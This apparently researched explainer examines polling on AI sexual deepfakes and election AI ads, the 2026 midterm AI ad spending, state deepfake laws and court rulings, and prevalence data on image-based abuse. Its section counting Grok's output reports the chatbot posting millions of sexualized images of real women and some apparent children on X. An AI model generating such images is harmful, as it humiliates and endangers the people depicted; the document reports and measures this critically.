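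Some surveys cited in this debate asked about something else. The Washington Stand, an outlet of the Christian conservative Family Research Council, linked apps that create fake nudes to a poll result in the headline of *As AI 'Nudify' Apps Proliferate, Polls Show Strong Majority of U.S. Voters* (2026). The poll covered 6,200 voters and was conducted by the Institute for Family Studies, a group that promotes marriage and family life. The article reported that 71% had a negative view of how AI will affect society. It described questions about workers, chatbots and company liability, but none about nudify apps or sexual images.

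The National Organization for Women (NOW) and Incogni, a company that sells a service for removing personal data from the internet, surveyed 10,000 American women on January 8–16. NOW's release, *Online Abuse of Women Escalating*, reported that only 14% thought current laws sufficiently protect victims of online abuse. That figure covers everything from cyberbullying to trolling, and sexual deepfakes are a small part of it. Among the other 86%, the release does not separate women who found the laws inadequate from those who didn't know. The survey also took place four months before platforms had to comply with the Take It Down Act's removal requirement.

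### Why advocacy polls can reach 90%

The subject itself partly explains the high figures. YouGov found 92% opposed to AI tools generating sexual content of children without any campaign behind the question, so a result near 90% is not in itself a sign of manipulation. The Institute for Family Studies also hired YouGov, to ask 2,000 Americans about chatbots that hold sexual conversations with minors. The institute's *Americans want AI safeguards by a 9 to 1 margin* reported that 93% of Harris voters and 96% of Trump voters opposed such chatbots.

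Question design can add to this, because some people tend to agree with whatever statement they are shown, especially when it sounds reasonable and they have not thought about it before. For example, the Program for Public Consultation's *Americans on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) presented arguments for and against requiring labels on deepfakes. 84% of respondents found it convincing that deepfakes could ruin a person's reputation, but 53% also found it convincing that existing laws can punish harmful deepfakes and that no new law covering all of them is needed. Since the two figures add up to 137%, at least 37% found both arguments convincing. In the end, 80% favored the labels.

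A campaigner against regulation could have asked only about the second argument, that existing laws are enough, and reported that most Americans agreed. *Americans overwhelmingly want free speech protected in AI regulation* (2026), a poll published in February by the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression, a free-speech group, reported that 72% were at least somewhat concerned about everyday uses of AI and that the same share were at least somewhat concerned about government regulation. At least 44% must have been concerned about both, but a sponsor on either side could cite only the figure that supports its case.

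Advocacy questions also tend to leave out trade-offs. The Oklahoma item was about companies that "knowingly" allow abuse, which few people would defend. A harder question would be whether a company should be liable when a user got around its reasonable precautions. Similarly, hardly anyone will object to officials prioritizing child protection when the question doesn't mention another priority that would have to wait.

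The think tank ITIF made related criticisms of a Blue Rose Research survey on AI and the economy. ITIF's *Polling as Propaganda* objected that respondents had to choose between helping workers and letting technology companies profit, and that they read loaded claims about a "rigged" economy before giving their views. It also objected that the survey report highlighted the 69% who thought a superintelligent AI would be mostly harmful, but gave little attention to an almost even split between optimists and pessimists about AI. ITIF has its own position in that debate, since it opposes what it calls anti-technology populism. The same problems are still worth checking for in any sponsored poll, including those on sexual imagery.

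The sponsors defend their polls by saying the public really does agree. Joe Dorman, who heads the Oklahoma institute, said that on this issue "the public is not divided," and his poll's 81% for "strongly support" is harder to dismiss as polite agreement than a total that included weaker support. John Tanagho of International Justice Mission went further, calling his group's results "a mandate." Dorman's argument is stronger because polls with other sponsors and methods support it, and the Maryland researchers found 86% support for a ban even after voters had read the objections. A mandate would require voters to care enough about the issue to reward or punish politicians for it. When International Justice Mission asked about this, nine in ten said they would be more likely to support officials who hold technology companies accountable. But people can say that about many issues in the same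 survey and have only one vote, so their answers don't show that this issue would decide it.

### Was the June poll the first?

Women Who Tech and Rad Campaign claimed their poll was the first to measure concern about sexual imagery of women. For imagery of children, they made the more cautious claim that it "fills a data gap."

The claim about women is wrong if read broadly. More than two years earlier, AIPI had measured how sexual deepfakes of one woman affected voters' concern about AI. *It Takes a Forum* (2026), a paper on the online communities that support the making of such images, cites a peer-reviewed 2024 study by Rebecca Umbach and three colleagues on the prevalence of synthetic intimate imagery and attitudes to it in 10 countries. Crest Advisory's work on concern in Britain and Slingshot Strategies' question about how Americans felt about Grok's images of women and children also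 came earlier.

A narrower version of the claim may be true. None of these surveys asked a national American sample to rate, on a standard scale, its concern about AI sexual imagery of women as a group. If the June poll was the first to do that, it added a new question to a subject pollsters already had a good deal of data on. The statement about children is fair, because the Oklahoma poll, which asked about concern three months earlier, surveyed only one party's voters in one state.

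### What holds across wordings

The most consistent finding is that Democrats and Republicans agree. The first four rows below come from YouGov's January survey and show the share opposed to letting AI tools generate each kind of material. The fifth row comes from the Program for Public Consultation's 2024 survey, the sixth from an August 2025 Boston University survey, and the last also from YouGov in January.

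| Question | Democrats | Independents | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Undressed" images of real adults | 83% | 77% | 80% |
| Explicit content of real adults without consent | 93% | 84% | 91% |
| "Undressed" images of children | 94% | 85% | 92% |
| Explicit content of children | 95% | 88% | 94% |
| Ban distribution of nonconsensual pornographic deepfakes | 87% | Not published | 85% |
| Require platforms to remove unauthorized deepfakes | 87% | Not published | 80% |
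| Major platforms regulate content too little | 70% | 52% | 47% |

These surveys provide good evidence for Kapin's claim that a bipartisan majority supports safeguards against sexual deepfakes, which her own published figures could not establish. Independents were somewhat less opposed than members of either party, partly because more of them answered "don't know." The gap between men and women was often larger than the gap between the parties. In January, 86% of women and 73% of men opposed "undressed" images of adults, compared with 85% of Harris voters and 73% of Trump voters.

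Democrats and Republicans agreed less, with a gap of 23 points, when YouGov asked about content rules in general without mentioning sexual images (last row). A bill that voters see as protecting people from sexual deepfakes may therefore have support in both parties that it would lose if opponents persuaded voters to see it as a law on online speech.

A Boston University survey suggests that this kind of framing affects even a sympathetic public. In the survey, 84% agreed that people should be protected from unauthorized AI copies of their voice and likeness, but only 75% agreed that people should have a right to license their likeness for AI training. Susanna Lee, who worked on the survey, said people were more comfortable with protection from harm than with ownership rights. As in the 2024 experiment, the weaker wording did not increase opposition. Disagreement was 7% on protection and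 6% on licensing, while the neutral share rose from 9% to 19%.

Majorities thus vary much more in size than in direction, and support for removing an image does not fully extend to prosecuting the person who made it. The surveys provide little evidence about public opinion on the two Senate bills, because none included a question about the fixed damages in the DEFIANCE Act or the wider sex-offender registration in the ENFORCE Act.

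## Surveys on AI in elections, and what the 2026 midterms showed

Concern in the June poll was highest about AI and elections, at 73%, and several other pollsters also asked about the subject. The vote on November 3, 2026 allows a comparison between what Americans expected and what campaigns did.

### What respondents were judging

In Marist Poll's *Election Security, March 2026* (2026), 85% of adults thought it likely or very likely that AI-created political content would spread misleading information about the elections. The share was above 80% regardless of party. The question measured expectation, not concern, so someone who expected a few fake videos could answer "very likely" without being much troubled. When Marist Poll asked the same people to name the biggest threat to safe elections, 26% chose misleading information of any kind and 33% chose voter fraud. In January 2020, when convincing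 AI video was still rare, misleading information was the top choice, at 35%.

Verasight asked about campaigns' use of AI in May 2026 and published the results in June. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) included a question on federal rules for political ads. AP-NORC's *State of the Facts 2026* (2026) covered AI and information more broadly. The Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE), which defends free speech, and the polling firm Morning Consult produced an older survey, *Voters strongly support prioritizing freedom of speech in potential AI regulation* (2025).

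| Survey | Fieldwork | Sample | Margin of error | What respondents judged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marist Poll | March 2–4, 2026 | 1,591 adults, by phone, text and online | ±2.8 points | Whether AI political content would spread misleading information |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | March 19–23, 2026 | 1,397 adults, random phone numbers | ±3.3 points | Federal rules on AI images or audio in political ads |
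| Verasight | May 13–18, 2026 | 1,000 adults, panel | ±3.2 points | Campaigns' use of AI to "write, edit, or generate" messages |
| AP-NORC | July 29–August 10, 2026 | 1,036 adults, panel recruited at random | ±4.1 points | AI's effect on finding and checking information |
| FIRE | May 13–15, 2025 | 2,005 registered voters, online | ±2 points | Regulation of AI content about elections |

Support for disclosure in these surveys depends heavily on the other answers offered. Women Who Tech and Rad Campaign found 42% in favor of making politicians disclose AI-generated content, and the Quinnipiac University Poll found 45% in favor of requiring disclosure in political ads. Both offered a ban as a separate answer, which 39% and 38% chose, respectively. Verasight offered no ban, and 91.6% chose some form of disclosure: 73.7% said campaigns should always disclose their use of AI, 9.9% wanted disclosure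 only for images, video or audio, and 8.0% only for misleading content. People who would have preferred a ban probably chose one of those answers. Adding the ban and disclosure answers together brings the other two polls to 81% and 83%, much closer to Verasight's total.

Verasight's question also covered far more than deepfakes. The answer that most respondents chose would require a campaign to disclose using AI to correct the grammar of an email. Support for disclosure is also high in questions limited to deepfakes. Voice of the People's *Common Ground 2026* (2026) reported that 86% of Americans wanted labels on any deepfake distributed publicly, including 88% of Democrats and 89% of Republicans.

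People object more to fabricated statements than to the use of AI itself. In a survey by the AAPC Foundation, which is linked to the trade association for political consultants, 73% called it unacceptable to use AI to create images or video for political ads. According to UA.News' *US identifies 220 political ads created partly with AI* (2026), 95% said the same of a video that shows an opponent saying something they never said.

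The ban in the June poll applied only to official government accounts. Huamani (2026), in *The White House vows 'the memes will continue'*, reported that the White House's official channels had promoted cartoonlike AI images, and that misinformation experts were alarmed by an edited but realistic picture of a civil rights attorney in tears after her arrest. YouGov's *Most Americans react negatively when shown three AI-generated videos* tested reactions to a politician's own posts, in this case videos that President Trump had posted. After watching one of former President Barack Obama being arrested and imprisoned, 69% disapproved of Trump posting it and 21% approved. These results are not interchangeable, because a voter may accept a crude joke from a candidate and still expect a government account to publish only real photographs.

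AP-NORC did not ask about campaign ads. It found that 34% thought AI would make it harder to know which information about the government is true, 22% thought it would make it easier, and 43% expected no difference. The two polls asked different questions, so the 34% is not directly comparable with Marist Poll's much higher 85%. Marist Poll asked whether AI would spread misleading information, while AP-NORC asked about the overall effect on knowing what is true and offered a neutral answer. Only 20% of AP-NORC's respondents said they found it easy to check whether AI-generated information was accurate.

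FIRE's survey is the main evidence that the public also worries about government regulation of AI-generated content. Sixty percent thought sharing such content did more harm to elections than regulating it. But 47% said protecting free speech in politics was the top priority, even if some deceptive content slipped through, while 37% put stopping deceptive content first. FIRE wrote that Americans "strongly believe" in putting free speech first, which overstates support for a view held by less than half the sample.

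FIRE also reported that 81% were concerned about officials abusing rules on AI election content to suppress criticism. FIRE's *Americans worry about AI in politics* reported that 45% were "extremely" or "very" concerned.

### AI ads in the 2026 campaign

The best record of how campaigns used AI comes from the Wesleyan Media Project, an academic group that tracks political advertising. Its researchers looked for news reports of AI ads, searched for ads with an AI disclaimer, and checked the ads they already tracked for signs of AI. They published running totals, beginning with *Cycle-to-date Total Approaches $2 Billion* in May.

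| Date of count | AI ads identified | Estimated spending | Share with an AI disclaimer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late May | 33 | About $20 million | 48% |
| Early September | 164 | Just under $80 million | 31% |
| October 11 | 220 | $137 million | 27% |
| Last weekend before the vote | Close to 300 | $187 million | Not reported |

The group had identified less than $50,000 of such spending for the whole 2024 election cycle. Republican candidates and their supporters were behind most of the 2026 ads. Their share of the spending was 83% in September, according to Wesleyan Media Project's *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026), and 88% in October, according to IBTimes UK's *$137M AI Ad Deluge Hits US Midterms* (2026). Their share had passed 90% by the end of the campaign.

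The researchers pointed out that their totals are too low, because nobody can reliably spot every use of AI and no federal rule requires sponsors to disclose it. The share with a disclaimer is probably too high, since labeled ads are easier to find than unlabeled ones. Its fall from 48% to 27% may partly reflect better detection. The number of labeled ads rose from about 16 to about 59, but unlabeled ads increased much faster. The totals also include ads that only used AI to enhance a picture, so they are not counts of deepfakes.

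Some of the ads were clearly deepfakes. NDTV's *AI-Generated Political Ads Flood US Midterms, Raising Deepfake Concerns* (2026) described a lifelike ad against Abdul El-Sayed, the Democratic candidate for the Senate in Michigan, that included a fabricated family photograph and showed him laughing at cards reading "Death to America" and "Celebrate 9/11." The sponsor, a political action committee aligned with Senator Ted Cruz, included an AI disclaimer. Another Republican group ran an ad with no disclaimer that showed Senator Jon Ossoff of Georgia having beauty treatments at a salon. Ossoff demanded its removal. In Texas, the campaign of Republican Ken Paxton made a video in which his opponent, James Talarico, appeared to make controversial statements. The AI label was on screen for three seconds, according to a CNBC report summarized in UA.News' *More than $187 million spent on AI political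 ads in the US*.

None of these ads was a sexual deepfake. An advertising tracker would probably miss sexual deepfakes of candidates, because people mostly share them on social media, in private messages and on pornography sites, without buying airtime. Researchers had already found sexual deepfakes of sitting congresswomen before the campaign. The Wesleyan figures do not measure how many candidates faced the same abuse in 2026.

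### Exposure and persuasion

A fake ad can affect a vote only if people see it and it changes whether or how they vote. Spending is weak evidence even that people saw an ad, since it doesn't measure who watched. Voters' own reports help a little. In March, 28% of respondents to the Quinnipiac University Poll said they had shared a video that they later found out was AI-generated, and 40% of voters in the Scripps News survey said AI ads had fooled them during the campaign. Those figures leave out everyone who was fooled and never learned of it, and may include people who wrongly decided that a real video was fake.

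The number of posts a foreign influence campaign publishes does not show how many people see them. CNA's *Why AI ads and foreign meddling did not seem to sway* reported that the Russian operation Doppelgänger published more than 150,000 posts on X and used over 1,000 automated accounts to boost them. The network analysis firm Graphika examined three China-linked groups of accounts on X and found that most of the attention they attracted came from within their own circles.

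Evidence on persuasion is even thinner. KPBS's *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (2026) relied largely on strategists, who said the ads were often too absurd to work, and on the losses of many Republicans the ads supported. El-Sayed and Talarico both won. But many polls had predicted the Democratic landslide, and a candidate can gain a point from an ad and still lose by five, so these results don't show that the ads had no effect. Paxton beat Senator John Cornyn in the Texas primary after an ad supporting Paxton showed a fake Cornyn dancing with a Democratic congresswoman, but his win alone doesn't show that the ad caused it.

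To measure persuasion, researchers would have to show an ad to randomly chosen people and compare their votes, or at least their voting intentions, with those of similar people who hadn't seen it. The post-election coverage cited no experiment of this kind on the 2026 ads. According to UA.News, a study by New York University's Center for Technology Policy suggested that AI ads probably do more to mobilize supporters or raise money than to change votes. If so, a campaign could find them worth buying even though they persuade almost nobody to switch candidates. There is no sign that AI ads decided the midterms, but the claim that they didn't sway voters goes beyond what anyone has measured.

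A University of California San Diego survey cited by KPBS found that 61% of voters were concerned that misleading deepfakes had an impact on the election. The figure was higher among Republicans (66%) than Democrats (58%), although Republican sponsors had paid for most of the ads. In May, 44.7% of Verasight's respondents said they would be less likely to support a candidate whose campaign used AI for its materials, and 11.0% said they would be more likely. But people often predict their own votes badly, and party loyalty usually outweighs a dislike of campaign methods.

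Some researchers think the main harm from election deepfakes can't be measured by counting changed votes. In Axios' *Welcome to the AI election where your eyes lie to you* (2026), the legal scholar Nathaniel Persily said the bigger worry was that bad actors could dismiss something real as a deepfake. Cailin O'Connor, a philosopher at the University of California, Irvine, added that viewers who know an ad is fake may still feel negatively about the person in it. Her argument applies even more strongly to sexual deepfakes, which can humiliate someone even if nobody believes they are real.

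AP-NORC found a trend that fits Persily's concern. The share of adults who said that seeing a photograph or video of something would not make them likely to consider it factual rose from 18% in 2020 to 26% in 2026, more than sampling error would explain. AP-NORC didn't ask why people had become more doubtful, so AI is the most obvious explanation but not an established one.

### State laws and the free-speech objection

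Federal law does not require political ads to disclose the use of AI, and bills against knowingly spreading deceptive AI recordings of federal candidates were still in committee in November. At least 29 states prohibit or restrict AI in campaign ads, according to a National Conference of State Legislatures count cited in FiftyPlusOne's *AI campaign ads are becoming more common* (2026).

Most of these states restrict ads that show a candidate doing or saying something that never happened by requiring a label disclosing that the ad was manipulated or made with AI. Many of the laws apply only in the last 60 or 90 days before an election, and many cover only material intended to injure a candidate. FiftyPlusOne gave the example of Spencer Pratt, a candidate for mayor of Los Angeles who published AI videos without labels. California law required labels only if he meant to harm a candidate or deceive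 voters, which is hard to prove. Such laws would do little for a candidate shown in a sexual deepfake, because labeling the image as fake doesn't remove it from circulation.

Critics object that stricter rules let the government decide which political speech is deceptive. FIRE's legislative counsel, John Coleman, argued that officials would abuse that power and that free expression is the better answer to misinformation. The First Amendment gives the argument some force because it protects satire and, outside narrow categories such as defamation and fraud, much false speech about politics. Officials who enforce a ban may also be judging attacks on their own party.

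Courts have accepted much of this reasoning. In October 2024 a federal judge in California, John Mendez, blocked most of a state law against distributing materially deceptive AI content about candidates around elections, and in August 2025 he struck the law down under the First Amendment. He also struck down a companion law that month, which required large platforms to remove or label such content, because a federal statute shields platforms from liability for what their users post. In Texas, a state appeals court found a law limiting AI in election ads unconstitutional, according to a December 2024 item in FIRE's *News Archive*. Challengers to other states' laws can use the arguments in these decisions, though the decisions do not invalidate those laws.

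Defenders of disclosure reply that a label burdens speech less than a ban, because the ad still runs and voters can judge it. The Supreme Court reasoned similarly about sponsorship notices in *Citizens United* in 2010. It struck down limits on corporate political spending but upheld rules that make sponsors say who paid for an ad, because those rules don't stop anyone from speaking. Mendez's 2024 order also left in place a labeling rule for audio-only messages. However, he objected to the size of the label that the California law required on satirical videos, which could have filled the whole screen and defeated the point of a joke as thoroughly as a ban.

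An AI label also differs from a "paid for by" line because it can cast doubt on the message itself. The AAPC Foundation tested this in a controlled study, using realistic ads and varying the disclaimer's presence, size and language. The foundation's *Disclosed But Not Understood* says voters may read disclaimers differently from what lawmakers intended and sometimes miss them altogether. A disclaimer lowered an ad's credibility even when the ad was traditionally produced, according to the Campaign Trend Podcast.

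Voters seem to respond to the label itself, so it may not help them tell a fabricated scene from a harmless use of AI, such as a computer-made background. The result also gives sponsors a reason to leave the label off, which may help explain why most did. The study comes from political consultants, who have an interest in the question because they would have to label their own work, but it tested the label's effect directly, which opinion polls on disclosure cannot do.

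### The White House and state AI laws

The Trump administration has tried to stop states from regulating AI on their own. In an executive order of December 11, 2025, Trump told the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and told the Commerce Department to identify state laws that it considered too burdensome. States with such laws could lose some federal broadband money. The order also called for a legislative proposal for a national framework that would override conflicting state laws.

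The president cannot repeal a state law by executive order, so the plan depends on judges or Congress. The Senate had already rejected one version in July 2025, when it voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill.

The order bars the legislative proposal from overriding state child-safety laws, but it sets no such limit on the task force's lawsuits. Its list of exemptions mentions neither election deepfakes nor sexual deepfakes of adults. State intimate-image laws that treat real and fabricated pictures alike are a less obvious target than laws written only for AI, because they do not regulate AI specifically.

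## How common the harm is: victim surveys and counts of images

Polls on AI sexual imagery measure how people feel about it, but not how often it happens or to whom. Researchers have tried to estimate the harm by surveying adults and teenagers, counting images and apps, and examining reports to the authorities. Their figures range from a few percent of adults to millions of images, largely because the studies count different things.

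### What adults report

In September 2026 Nicola Henry of RMIT University in Melbourne and her colleagues published a survey of just over 7,200 adults in the US, the UK and Australia. They asked respondents whether, since they turned 18, anyone had used AI to create or alter an intimate image of them without consent, shared such an image, or threatened to share one. HealthDay (2026) reported that 7% had experienced at least one of these. Just over 4% said someone had created an image, about 4% said someone had shared one, and just under 4% said someone had threatened to. Those figures add up to about 12%, so many victims had experienced more than one form of abuse.

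According to UNN's *One in 15 adults has experienced abuse involving AI-generated images*, the study used the same dataset as earlier work on people who commit this abuse. For that dataset, the market research company Sago recruited 7,231 people from its own online panels, about 2,400 in each country (Hedrih, 2026, *Perpetrators of AI sexual abuse often view their actions as a joke*). The margin of sampling error on the 7% would be only about 0.6 points, but careless answers matter more for a rare experience than for a majority opinion. If 3 in 100 respondents wrongly ticked "yes," they would make up more than 40% of the apparent victims, while the same error would barely change a poll result of 67%.

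Press coverage of the study gave no separate US rate for victims. Xinhua's *1 in 15 adults experience AI-generated image-based abuse* (2026) put the Australian rate at 7.7%. If each country had the same number of respondents, the American and British rates would average about 6.6%, but either could be well above or below that. Hedrih reported that 3.2% of the whole sample admitted creating, sharing or threatening to share sexual deepfakes, including 6.1% in the UK, 3.5% in Australia and 2.6% in the US. With equal groups, those three rates would average 4.1%, so at least one of the figures, possibly the American one, is wrong or measures something else.

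It is also unclear how fast the abuse is growing. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites an earlier survey of over 16,000 people in 10 countries, in which 2.2% said someone had generated nonconsensual intimate images of them. The new study's figure for creation is about twice as high, but only two of its three countries were in the earlier survey. Henry said researchers do not yet know how quickly wider access to AI is increasing the number of victims.

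In the earlier survey, *Non-Consensual Synthetic Intimate Imagery*, Umbach, Henry and colleagues (2024) found that people in countries with specific laws still reported abuse, and took this as a sign that the laws do not deter it well enough. But some abuse would continue even if a law deterred many people. To judge deterrence, researchers would have to compare rates of abuse before and after a law took effect, or between otherwise similar countries with and without such a law.

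Google funded the 2026 study, and one of its authors, Rebecca Umbach, works there. Google has an interest in the subject because it makes AI image tools and its app store has carried apps for undressing people in photographs. Henry nevertheless used the results to argue that technology companies should do more to prevent the abuse, a conclusion that doesn't obviously suit Google.

### Why more men than women report it

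Surprisingly, 10.2% of men reported some form of the abuse, compared with 3.8% of women. Xinhua described these as rates for any of the three forms, which fits the total of 7%. HealthDay described them as the shares who said someone had created images of them, which can't be right, because only about 4% of the whole sample reported creation. The rates for men and women imply that men made up more than 70% of the victims, whereas the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes nonconsensual AI imagery as overwhelmingly targeting women and girls.

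Blackmail probably explains part of the difference between men and women. An extortionist who contacts men online no longer needs a real intimate photograph to threaten them, and 56% of victims in Henry's study said they knew the perpetrator only online. But an earlier study by some of the same researchers, covered in New Atlas' *‘Sextortion’ among adults more common than you think*, found that 15.7% of men and 13.4% of women in 10 countries had received a threat to share their intimate images. That gap is much smaller than in the new study, where men were 2.7 times as likely as women to report abuse, so something else must be contributing unless AI has changed whom blackmailers target.

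Some of the incidents may have been jokes between men. Twelve percent of male victims thought the image was funny and 11% were "OK with it," compared with 4% and 1% of female victims. Among people who admitted sharing sexual deepfakes, the most common reason given was fun or a joke, and more had shared images of men (56%) than of women (41%). But jokes can't account for most of the gap between men and women, because 71% of male victims reacted negatively. That is about 7% of all men, still well above the 3.8% of women who reported any abuse.

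Careless answers could also have affected the results. Men, younger adults, members of ethnic minorities and people with disabilities were more likely both to report being victims and to admit abusing others. The pattern may be real, since the researchers' earlier study of sextortion also found a large overlap between victims and perpetrators. But respondents who click "yes" without reading would produce the same pattern, and opt-in polls are already less reliable for some of these groups.

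The survey may also miss more women than men. People can report an image only if they know about it. A blackmailer has to contact the victim, while users of a closed forum can trade images of a woman for years without her knowing. Henry said the true scale may be greater for this reason, but nobody has measured whether the effect differs by sex.

Female victims reported worse effects than male victims did. Of the women, 42% feared for their safety and 43% felt depressed, compared with 18% and 26% of the men. If those percentages apply to everyone who reported abuse, about 1.6% of all women and 1.8% of all men had been abused and feared for their safety, and about 1.6% of women and 2.7% of men had been abused and felt depressed. So although abuse tends to hurt a female victim more, at least as many men as women may suffer seriously.

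*Prevalence and Impacts of Image-Based Sexual Abuse Victimization* (Umbach, Henry and Beard, 2025) found that 22.6% of adults surveyed in 10 countries had experienced image-based abuse in general, including abuse involving real photographs. Men and women experienced it at similar rates, but women suffered more harm, as in the 2026 study. The large difference in rates between men and women in the 2026 study therefore needs confirmation from a survey with a random sample.

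Women Who Tech and Rad Campaign published figures only on concern about women and children. Their 67% is a fair measure of concern about women, but their poll left out men, who report this abuse most often in Henry's study. Readers can't tell from the poll whether Americans worry about men too, and the 67% should not be used as a measure of concern about sexual deepfakes in general. The DEFIANCE Act would let men and women sue on the same terms.

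Victims and perpetrators also gave different accounts of how they knew each other. Perpetrators most often said they had targeted current or former partners, but only 30% of victims had met or interacted with the perpetrator in person. Professional extortionists are unlikely to join a consumer survey panel and admit what they do, which may explain much of the mismatch. The victims' answers are more worrying for a law that relies on private lawsuits, because 14% of victims knew nothing about the perpetrator, and someone known only by an online account may be hard to sue.

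### Children and teenagers

Henry's study covered only what happened to people as adults. A useful source on American minors is a survey of 1,200 people aged 13 to 20 that the nonprofit Thorn conducted in the fall of 2024. About 1 in 17 said they had been the target of a deepfake nude, and about 1 in 8 knew someone who had. The survey is a poor guide to the current rate among minors because its sample included young adults and it took place more than a year before the Grok episode.

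A newer Australian study, *AI and non-AI facilitated online child sexual victimisation* (Cubitt, Logos and colleagues, 2026), covered the same kind of harm in more depth, using a national survey of adolescents. According to ICMEC Australia's *AI- and non-AI online child sexual victimisation, disclosures and help seeking*, the sample was 1,894 people aged 16 to 18, and AI was involved in more than one in four cases of image-based child sexual abuse.

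Kate Chaney's *AI now used in one in four cases* (2026), a page on the Australian member of parliament's website, added that at least 1 in 25 had experienced online sexual victimization involving AI before turning 18, or had a close friend who had. The page equated this to at least one young person in every final-year classroom. The 1 in 25 includes teenagers whose only connection is a friend's experience, and several friends of one victim could all count, so the figure does not mean there is one victim per class.

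School reports suggest that most teenage targets are girls. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that schools have described students using "nudify" apps, mostly on female classmates. These apps make a clothed person in a photograph appear undressed. Such reports come from schools that noticed a problem, so they can't establish how common it is. But they show that some of the people who make these images are children, which complicates any response that relies on prison terms or large damages.

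### Counts of Grok's images

At least four groups counted the sexualized images that Grok posted on X around New Year 2026. The best-known early figure came from Genevieve Oh, a deepfake researcher. The Star's *Musk’s Grok AI generated thousands of undressed images per hour on X* (2026) reported that she analyzed 24 hours of Grok's public posts and found about 6,700 an hour that were "sexually suggestive or nudifying." The article does not explain how she classified them.

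The others described their methods in more detail. In *Grok Unleashed*, a report for the research group AI Forensics, Bouchaud (2026) used Google's Gemini model to classify 20,000 images and checked 100 by hand. In the New York Times article *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) used one AI model to find images of women and another to judge whether they were sexual, then reviewed a selection. The Center for Countering Digital Hate's *Grok floods X with sexualized images of women and children* (2026) drew a random sample from 4.6 million images. The center campaigns against online abuse, and Musk sued it in 2023 over its research on X. A court dismissed the suit, and an appeal was pending in January 2026.

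| Count | Period | Images examined | What counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bouchaud | December 25–January 1 | 20,000 | A person in minimal attire, such as underwear or a bikini | 53% of images |
| Oh | 24 hours, January 5–6 | Not stated | "Sexually suggestive or nudifying" images | About 6,700 an hour |
| Conger and colleagues | December 31–January 8 | 525,000 | Sexualized images of women | At least 41%, or 1.8 million |
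| Center for Countering Digital Hate | December 29–January 8 | 20,000 | Photorealistic people in sexual poses or situations, in underwear or swimwear, or with sexual fluids | 65%, or 3.0 million |

When averaged over the days each covers, the totals are closer, at about 8,300 images an hour for the Times estimate and about 11,400 for the center's. The center's is higher partly because it included men and children. Oh's count of 6,700 an hour is the lowest, even though it covers a time near the peak of the episode. She probably captured only part of Grok's output. She calculated that 85% of Grok's images were sexualized, which implies a total of about 7,900 images an hour if both of her figures describe the same day, while the Times data average more than 20,000.

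The center defined "sexualized" broadly enough to include ordinary swimwear, so its total includes pictures that are not sexual deepfakes. Because it did not collect the users' requests or the original pictures, it could not tell how many images showed real people, how many of those people had consented, or how many of the originals were already sexual. The number of people harmed could be far smaller than the estimated 3 million sexualized images.

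One person can also appear in many images. Conger and colleagues noted that a large forum for fake sexual videos had 43,000 videos of 3,800 people at its peak in 2023, or about 11 videos each. This is another reason women can outnumber men in counts of images while men report more abuse in a survey. In Bouchaud's sample, 81% of the people in minimal attire appeared to be women. Counts of public posts also leave out private threats, which may make up much of what men report.

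The estimates for children are based on small counts. The center found 101 sexualized images of people who appeared to be children in its sample of 20,000, and from that it estimated a total of about 23,000. Sampling error alone gives a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000, which does not account for the uncertainty of judging age from a picture. In an equally large sample that ended a week earlier, Bouchaud found 30 images of young women or girls in minimal attire after checking the youngest-looking subjects by hand. Bouchaud's headline figure, that 2% of images showed someone who looked 18 or younger, includes pictures that were not sexual.

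Whatever the exact total, Grok's output surged. It posted 4.4 million images in the nine days the Times studied, 14 times as many as in the previous nine days. Oh found that five other leading websites for such material averaged 79 new undressing images an hour. Her figure for Grok was 85 times as high, though it seems to include milder pictures.

### Nudify apps

The Tech Transparency Project, an American watchdog group, found 55 apps in Google's store and 47 in Apple's that could easily create nonconsensual sexualized images of women, according to the *TTP Report* (2026) from its parent organization, Campaign for Accountability. Mobile Marketing Reads' *Investigation finds dozens of AI “nudify” apps operating across the App Store* reported that 38 of the apps were in both stores, which makes 64 different apps in total.

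The group counted any app that could remove a woman's clothing or put her in a sexually suggestive scene, whatever else the app was for. People had downloaded these apps more than 700 million times, according to Engadget's *Apple and Google reportedly still offer dozens of AI ‘nudify’ apps* (2026). Many of them may have wanted an ordinary photo editor or face-swapping game, so the total is better evidence of how easily people can get these tools than of how often they use them for abuse. Apple rated some of the apps as suitable for children as young as four.

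Each company removed more than two dozen apps after the investigation. Tech Transparency Project then tested the stores' search functions and published the results in April as *Dangerous by Design*. Investigators entered seven search terms in each store, then downloaded and tested the top 10 apps for each term. They found 46 different apps, and roughly 40% of the apps in the results could show women nude or scantily clad, according to International Business Times UK's *'Nudify' Apps Still Appear In Apple, Google Platforms Despite Policy Bans*.

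In January, the group searched for whatever apps were available and found 64. In April, it checked only the top search results and found about 18. Because the methods differed, the lower count isn't evidence that fewer apps were available. The April test does show that such apps were still easy to find after the removals.

### Reports to the national center

The National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), an American nonprofit, collects reports of online child sexual exploitation through its CyberTipline. According to NCMEC, reports involving generative AI rose from 4,700 in 2023 to 67,000 in 2024 and 1.5 million in 2025. These totals depend heavily on how hard companies look, because federal law requires online services to report apparent child sexual abuse material they know about, but not to search for it.

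NCMEC explained in *The Work Never Stops* that the 1.5 million includes any report with a "nexus" to generative AI and child sexual exploitation. The reports involve images its staff labeled as AI-generated, as well as chats, other files and activity in which AI played some role, so the figure is not a count of AI-generated abuse images.

Amazon AI Services submitted most of the reports, 1.1 million, after detecting possible CSAM in its training data, the material used to build AI models. NCMEC said those reports contained no information about offenders or victims that investigators could act on. A post by Stanford CIS, a law and technology center, examined the 380,000 reports that Amazon submitted in the first half of the year. Amazon's software had compared files with a database of known images of real victims, and the company said none of its reports concerned AI-generated material.

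Some of the 1.1 million may not have involved abuse material. In The Star's *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material* (2026), an Amazon spokesperson said the company deliberately set a broad threshold for its scans, which produced a high percentage of false positives. The true matches still matter, because each is a record of a real child's abuse that ended up in data for building AI, but they don't measure how many people use AI to make new images.

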